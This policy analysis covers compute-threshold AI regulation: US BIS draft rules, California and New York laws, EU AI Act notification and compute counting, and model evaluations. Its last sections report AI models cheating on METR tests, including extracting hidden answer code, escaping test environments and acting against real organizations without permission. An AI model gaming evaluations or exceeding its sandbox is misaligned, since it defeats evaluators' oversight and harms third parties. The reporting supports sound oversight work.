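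Ansari argues that the order showed compute-based reporting to be administratively workable, but the evidence is limited. BIS collected information once, through a mandatory survey sent in January 2024 to companies it had already identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models. The quarterly system never ran, nor did the cloud reporting that the order called for, so they provide no evidence about late filings, false answers or companies that BIS had failed to identify.

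### Identifying cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published its draft rule for cloud providers eight months before the one for developers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, similar in principle to banks' identity checks. It covers American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. This includes American resellers but not foreign subsidiaries. The draft also covers services such as content delivery and proxy networks, so many of the companies and most of the accounts would have nothing to do with AI training.

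A provider would first have to find out whether a new customer was foreign, which means asking Americans for information too. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the rule would not apply. A beneficial owner is a person who controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. For foreign customers and owners, the provider would collect:

- names and addresses, including the places where the customer would use the service
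- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to access or manage the account, with dates and times

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods that suited its business. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers because verifying them would be too burdensome. Each provider would need a written plan for customers it could not verify, including when to restrict or close their accounts. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

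A provider that sells through a foreign reseller may not know who the reseller's customers are. Under the draft, American providers could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a similar identification program. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct problems would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The reseller's customer records would stay abroad, so the provider would have to judge from a distance whether the reseller was really checking identities.

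Each provider would also certify its program to Commerce once a year. The first certification would describe how the provider checks identities and detects large training runs, state how many customers it has, list its foreign resellers and give details of unverified foreign accounts. Later certifications would update this information and confirm that the provider had reviewed its program. The department could carry out its own assessments or request an audit. Providers with an approved program for preventing abuse of their services could be exempted from most of these duties, but would still have to report training runs.

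### Reporting foreign training runs

A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not set a FLOP threshold in the draft. It planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them, so it could respond quickly to changes in technology, but providers would have to keep checking for a new definition.

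The report would identify the customer and estimate the number of operations in the run. It would also give the expected start and finish dates, the type of accelerator, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the weights. The provider would have to describe any security breaches involving model weights or source code in the previous four years. It could supply the accelerator type from its own records, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the other technical details.

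The duty to report would apply when the provider knew about the run or knew that one was highly likely. Ignoring obvious evidence would not be a defense. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The American company would have to report if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train a covered model. In another example, a training job doesn't meet the technical conditions when it starts, but does after changes during training. A provider would therefore have to review some contracts after signing them.

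Foreign resellers would send their reports to the American provider, which would have 30 days from the transaction to pass them to Commerce. The department could ask either kind of filer for more information, but the training report would not be a request for permission. A separate part of the draft would let the Commerce Secretary prohibit accounts for particular foreign customers or countries based on evidence of malicious cyber activity, regardless of the number of operations in a training run.

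Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported customer identification in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* but recommended delaying the AI reporting duties until allies had adopted complementary rules. Without such rules, a foreign developer could avoid an American report by renting from a foreign cloud company.

### What the cloud draft would cost

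The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the draft would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The lower count includes only a core group of cloud companies. The higher one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most did not resell cloud computing. The table uses BIS's 7 percent discount rate to spread start-up costs over ten years, so its low total is slightly higher than $270,672.

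| Annual cost to providers | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing an identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling reports on resellers and training runs | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
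| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

Checking customers and updating the program make up 84 percent of the high estimate. Reports on AI training fall in the last category, which is less than a tenth of the total and also includes the work on resellers. BIS does not give separate figures for the two. BIS allowed about 20 minutes for a training report, which may be enough to send details already on file but looks optimistic if the provider has to get four years of security history from a customer.

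The low estimate assumes that each provider opens 100 new foreign accounts a year, and the high estimate assumes 1,000. BIS put the cost of checking an account at $39. A large cloud company that opened 100,000 such accounts a year would spend $3.9 million on these checks, over 14 times the low estimate for the whole industry. The high estimate may include far too many small resellers, but it could still understate the cost to the largest providers.

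BIS also estimated that the rule would cost the government $409,200, based on 500 notifications, with two officials spending ten hours on each at $102.30 an hour. Those figures actually multiply to:

500 × 2 × 10 × $102.30 = $1,023,000

Even the higher result covers only the time spent reviewing notifications. Auditing providers and investigating false identities would cost more.

BIS estimated that providers would spend 245,229 hours learning about the draft cloud rule and setting up and running their identification programs, compared with 5,000 hours a year for all the reports in the draft developer rule. The work of identifying customers depends mainly on the number of accounts. A cloud rule meant only for AI training could reduce that work by requiring checks only when a customer reserves a large number of accelerators, but it would not meet the cloud draft's other aim of identifying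 foreign hackers, who may need only one cheap server.

### What is left of the cloud draft

The draft cloud rule is based on two executive orders. Trump signed the first, which covers customer identification, in January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The second, Executive Order 14110, covers the duties concerning foreign resellers and training runs. Its revocation therefore removed the instruction to require AI reports but not the instruction to require identity checks.

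FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rules, listed no final version of the draft cloud rule in February 2026. BIS could finish the customer identification part under the 2021 order. It would need another legal basis or a new instruction from the president to bring back the training reports.

### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies already keep much of the information needed to calculate FLOP. Their billing and hardware records include the accelerator type, number of chip-hours, network arrangement and power draw. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues rated the use of these records as highly feasible in 2024 because providers collect them anyway for billing, improving their service and detecting fraud.

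From these records a provider can calculate the most operations that a customer could have performed:

maximum operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

An H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a run of 10^26 operations requires at least 27.8 million chip-hours, or about 69 million at 40 percent of peak speed. A customer that has used fewer than 27.8 million cannot have reached the threshold at that precision. The provider could watch for customers approaching that figure without access to their data or code, and Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for warnings at set fractions of a threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, 27.8 million chip-hours cost about $56 million, so few customers would trigger a warning.

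A cloud customer can run up a large bill without doing a large training run, for example by serving a finished model or running thousands of small experiments. Workload classification can help distinguish these uses from a large training run. The provider also doesn't know whether the customer is continuing to train a model it started elsewhere.

A cloud company also cannot see what a customer rents from its competitors. Suppose a developer uses 25 million H100-hours at each of three cloud companies. At 40 percent of peak speed, the total is enough for a run of just over 10^26 operations, but each company's records would show too little computing for such a run. Splitting the work between sites makes training harder. However, an agency could detect it only with reports on customers well below the threshold and a reliable way to match their names across companies.

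When a company trains on its own machines, no outside company has a rental contract or bill to compare with the developer's report. Google, for example, keeps the records of its own TPU use. The draft rule for cloud companies would also have missed American developers that rent, because it covered only foreign customers. A cloud company would have had to report a French laboratory's training run but not OpenAI's, which BIS would have learned about from OpenAI itself under the draft rule for developers.

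### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS has not treated the sale of cloud computing as an export, so a company could generally rent restricted chips to a foreign customer without the license it would need to ship them. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote use of controlled technology and punish violations. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access To Critical Technology* (Wise, 2026) explains that cloud companies have built their compliance systems around the existing interpretation for almost twenty years. Under the Act, they would need to check foreign customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions.

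The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Wise noted that month that it still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519.

BIS has since used its existing powers over chip exports to control some remote access. Its November rule makes exporters find out about a data center's customers. The bill would let BIS regulate the cloud company directly. Under either system, a license would depend on the customer and the technology it used, so officials would not have to calculate the FLOP in a training run.

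### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Both states place most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including revenue from affiliated companies.

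| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Office that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
| Fees | None | Large developers help to pay for the office |
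| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A large developer in California must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that describes the model and summarizes the risk assessments. Its main regular filing to the state summarizes any assessments of risk from using its models inside the company, and is due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. The company must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

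Developers don't have to give the FLOP total or announce an upcoming training run in any of these filings. The threshold determines which developers are covered, but each developer calculates its own total. If a company decided that its run was just below 10^26 FLOP and filed nothing, the California attorney general would need another reason to investigate. The revenue test is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts.

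California's count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other major changes to a model, while the BIS draft left unclear whether these counted. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would exceed California's threshold. How to count is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. The second company may not know how many operations the first used, particularly if the model was free to download.

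New York's registration requirement gives its office a list of large developers to contact, though the list still depends on companies coming forward. Developers, rather than taxpayers, pay for supervision through fees, as banks and insurers already do at the Department of Financial Services. If the office had ten employees costing $250,000 each and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $312,500 a year. In California, the state budget covers the cost of receiving and reading the filings.

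A company that operates in both states has to prepare for two incident-reporting deadlines and file with two offices. It can reuse much of its framework and risk assessment, so the second state probably adds less work than the first. Unlike Illinois, neither state requires an independent auditor to check the filings.

These are disclosure laws, and neither office has to approve a model before its release. Registration in New York identifies the company without judging whether its model is safe. Officials can seek penalties if a developer fails to file or makes false statements. A licensing office would need enough technical staff to decide on each model by its launch date, or developers would have to wait.

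### Federal licensing bills

Some members of Congress have proposed federal review before a model's release. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. They would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

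The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is close to a licence because developers could not legally release a covered model without taking part in the testing program, although no official would have to certify that the model is safe. The Energy Department would still need secure computers, people able to test the models, and storage for weights that could be worth billions of dollars to a thief. BIS's 5,000-hour estimate is of little use for predicting the cost, because it covers companies answering questions about tests, while this program would require the government to run them.

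## The European Union's notification system for large training runs

BIS never finished its reporting rule, but the European Union has had a similar one in force since August 2, 2025. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies but could not penalize them until August 2, 2026, when it gained its full powers. An amendment to the act six days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change model developers' duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

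The act separates ordinary general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, from those "with systemic risk". Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as having systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

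The rules apply to companies that offer a model in the EU, wherever they train it, so the AI Office does not need to know where the chips are. A developer in Texas with customers in the EU must comply and appoint a representative there. Internal use can also count as offering a model, for example if a company needs the model to provide a service to others in the EU.

### Notifying the Commission

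The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the provision as amended, gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after it learns that the model will. Companies reserve computing power well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the company has to keep tracking the total during training and any further development of the model.

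A company that decides on April 20 to start a two-month run on May 1 would have to notify the Commission by May 4. Under the BIS draft, it could have waited until July 15. Neither system requires the company to wait for a reply before training.

The notice is short. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the company estimated it. The company contacts the AI Office at an email address that the European Commission set up for this. Developers of open-source models above the threshold must also notify, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

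If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company. The procedure does not include a chip registry or reports from cloud companies, so officials have no routine way to discover an undeclared run. However, the rules cover models on the European market, which officials can see. If a company releases a model that performs as well as its rivals' and has not filed a notice, officials have an obvious reason to ask about it.

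### Contesting the label

A company whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. It submits the argument with its notice and has to prove that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts. The Commission also advises the company to describe the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. Promised safeguards are not grounds for removing the label, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk.

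Before rejecting the argument, officials have to send the company a draft decision, let it see its file and hear its response. The duties apply while officials consider the argument. They end when officials tell the company that they accept it, but the company has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The company may ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal, but it must present new evidence.

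Officials reading an ordinary notice mostly check arithmetic. Deciding an objection is much harder, because they may have to judge a model that does not exist yet. A licensing office would face that difficulty with every application.

### What follows a notice

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for officials, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers can skip the first two duties if their model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. According to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025), a developer whose model has systemic risk must also evaluate it, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse.

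These duties continue for the life of the model. The Commission treats the large pre-training run and all the developer's later changes as part of the same model. A developer that fine-tunes its model five times therefore updates one file instead of sending five notices. The developer needs no approval before releasing any version.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of the code. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must show in its own way that it meets them, which probably takes officials longer to assess.

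Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In early answers to questions about the act, the Commission said that "a handful of companies" developed such models. Many more models exceed the lower limit of 10^23 operations. When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 of them and another 126 that might qualify.

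### Counting the operations

A company can estimate its total from its hardware or from the design of the model. For the hardware method, suppose it runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

The design method uses the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable weights, and the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training software works out how to correct it. If the same company was training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, the total is:

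6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion = 9.6 × 10^24 operations

The two answers differ by only 8 percent, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. One likely cause of such a gap is that chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The hardware total includes these repeats unless the company subtracts them, which the guidelines allow.

The Commission accepts any estimation method if the company believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. For an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24, that allows a true total from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. The company must also notify if it is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, so a cautious company would notify here. A 30 percent margin is workable for deciding who should file a notice but far too wide for a tax on each operation, where the same error could change the bill by millions.

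Much of the work is in deciding what to include. The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts toward the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the company discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
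| Training any existing weights that the company merges into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Synthetic data could push the design-based total in the example above past the 10^25 threshold. Suppose the company had an earlier model of the same size write 2 trillion tokens of private training text and kept only a tenth of it. All 2 trillion tokens count, including those it discarded. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25. An auditor would need records of the discarded text to check that figure.

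The short formula also fails for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, a common design called mixture of experts. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to all its parameters would give 9 × 10^25, twenty times as much. Under the guidelines, companies can use the short formula only for certain "dense" models, which use every parameter. For other models, they are to count the operations in each pass through the model.

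Every operation counts the same, whatever the bit length of the numbers, unlike in TPP. This removes the ambiguity in the BIS draft's cluster limit, but a company using the hardware method must still use the chip's peak speed for the number format it trained in. Using an H100's 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run would double the result.

An outsider can make the same calculations but has to guess some inputs. For one unnamed language model, the Commission took 370,000 H100-hours from the developer's published description and assumed the chips ran at half their peak speed, which gave 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If it had assumed 40 percent, the result would have been about 5.3 × 10^23. An outsider would need the developer's logs to tell which figure is closer.

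### When another company modifies the model

The Commission generally treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could use up to 10^25 on changes without taking on any of the provider's duties. A company that exceeds that threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Its technical documentation need only cover its own changes.

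The second company often doesn't know how much compute the first one used, a problem that California's law doesn't resolve. Under the EU guidelines, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold of 10^25. But the first company stayed under the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original amount, so it does not become a provider. Under the guidelines' rough test, neither has to notify, though a single company doing all the work would. The Commission could still designate the model if it learned of the model and judged it capable enough.

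### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has about 145 employees, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, and a researcher estimated that around 35 of them supervise the most powerful models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the number at 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying a Politico report, puts it at 37. The team, known as unit A3, is one of six in the office. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they are new recruits for the same work, the team will roughly double, but 38 is so close to the other counts that AP may be describing the existing unit.

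Recruitment has been difficult. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the director of the whole office also ran the unit. Its head since January, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms policy but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. Dagens PS reports that the EU's rigid pay scales can't match what AI companies offer and that the work will probably need more than 150 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

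At an illustrative €150,000 per official, the present 36 officials would cost €5.4 million a year, and 160 would cost €24 million. Only a handful of companies send notices, so few officials need to spend their time on them. The staff mainly read risk assessments and test models, work that a chip levy does not require.

### Powers in force since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents and other information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP. In serious cases, the AI Office can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

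Some evidence comes from outside the companies' own filings. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an inbox through which engineers and contractors can report a developer anonymously and answer follow-up questions. A tip from an engineer could reveal an undeclared training run that no public document would show. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use a separate channel if they suspect its developer of breaking the rules. A complaints form for the general public doesn't cover the duties of model developers.

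The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of some of the world's most advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

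The requests were probably legally binding, as Mondaq describes them, although Mätzler reports that their title was "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the office supervises, a company can ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it sends a false or misleading answer. Mondaq does not mention that model developers can ignore requests in this way, and they have to give the Commission what it needs to check their compliance.

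On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it will have to rely more on developers and outside evaluators.

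Observers disagree about how officials should use their time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that officials should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against spending all the resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

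Help Net Security reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until a company can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. Such an order would also take more work to administer, because officials would have to decide when the company had fixed the problem.

### What it costs a developer

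Estimating the compute takes little work for a developer that already tracks its chips. Evaluations, security and the staff who write risk assessments cost more, and those costs don't rise in proportion to the size of the training run.

The 30-day run in the example uses 7.2 million H100-hours, which cost $14.4 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. If the developer employs ten people at $250,000 each to meet its duties, the team costs $2.5 million a year, or 17 percent of the cost of the run. For a run a hundred times larger, the same team would cost less than 0.2 percent. A leading developer would need a larger team, but nowhere near a hundred times larger. Relative to the cost of the run, the burden is therefore heaviest for companies just above the threshold. A chip levy has the opposite pattern, because the tax rises with the number of chips while the cost of the paperwork stays low.

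The Commission once estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing now costs less than that, though a complete estimate would add staff, data and experiments. As the price falls, more companies can afford to train models that reach the threshold.

### Whether 10^25 is the right number

The act is aimed at the most advanced models, but its threshold is fixed, so it may cover too many models as compute grows. If compute kept doubling every six months, the pace that Sastry and colleagues measured, the largest runs would have become about 25 times larger between August 2024, when the act entered into force, and December 2026. A model just above 10^25 could then be well behind the leaders, but its developer would have the same duties as OpenAI.

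The compute threshold can also miss capable models. A company can train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one and leave the larger model's training compute out of the total. Mixture-of-experts designs get more capability from each operation. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable measure at present, partly because companies can estimate it easily.

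Officials can correct these errors one model at a time, by accepting a developer's objection or designating a model below the threshold. Each decision takes far longer than checking a number against the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold for all models, or add benchmarks and other indicators, by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

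The Commission says the threshold is "currently under review". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes a report on an internal note, lists the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and further work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items it had set aside. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match California and New York and reduce the number of filers, but the AI Office would have to find and designate more of the capable models below the new threshold. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly, but a company can't run them on a model it hasn't trained, so they couldn't replace compute for giving notice before a run begins.

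## Capability evaluations and independent audits

A licensing office has to decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous enough to justify refusing it a licence. The EU's AI Office has had the power to test models only since August, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its reports are the clearest public account of the work involved in such a decision.

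### One evaluation, from access to report

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave AISI early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Developers give AISI their models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. A company could therefore refuse, so a licensing office would need a legal right to test.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden information. AISI sorts these challenges into difficulty levels, from non-expert to expert. At the two hardest levels, it averaged the results of five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

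The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks in many steps. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second range that simulates industrial equipment, but AISI warns that this doesn't prove the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers along the way.

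AISI published its results within a week of Anthropic's announcement. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Its test ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI could leave that question open because it only had to inform the government. A licensing officer would have to use the same findings to grant or refuse a license, and no law sets a limit on how many of the 32 steps a model may complete.

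AISI does not give the cost or the staff hours, but its token limits allow a rough estimate of computing costs. Ten attempts at one range use up to 1 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million. Five runs of each challenge in a suite of 50 hard capture-the-flag challenges would use up to 12.5 billion tokens and cost up to $312,500.

Writing the tests takes skilled labor. AISI reported in 2024 that its evaluation suites had taken "thousands of hours" to build. At $125 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $625,000. AISI also has to build harder ranges, because it now expects those without defenders to become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

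### What a result can prove

When a model completes a task, the tester knows it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). Even the three successes out of ten on The Last Ones are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

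The result also depends on how much the tester spends. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, cites Drew Breunig's point that using more tokens costs more money. An agency with a small budget could therefore find the same model less capable than a richer agency would. A licensing law would have to specify the token budget, or developers would have grounds to dispute the result.

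A judgment about a model's capabilities can go out of date in weeks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, about a month after the first results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. An office that licensed the April version would have had to test again in May or let its decision cover a more capable model than the one it had examined.

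### METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods the task ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

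METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

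The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. By comparison, the European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent in a company's count of its training operations. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem extends beyond one model or one tester. Testers have to read the records of what a model did, because a score alone doesn't show how the model got it.

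METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a licensing office would have to defend a similar one before a court or legislature, using evidence that came partly from the applicant.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, the model's written reasoning and a version without safeguards. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

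### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 the tests caused security incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration on the platform of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left the connection open.

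AISI had a similar incident that month, although it had deliberately given the models internet access to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models. In ten runs, models acted against real people and organizations without permission. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting harm.

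Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. It soon restarted its internal tests, but external tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters. If the law had required an outside cyber test before release, the office would have had to delay every pending application or decide without the test.

External testing has resumed under stricter conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

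- use a sealed computing environment, normally without internet access, and check the seal before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision
- confirm that each task has a solution, because models look for other routes when it doesn't
- tell the model which systems and actions are out of bounds
- monitor every run as it happens and stop any that breaks those limits

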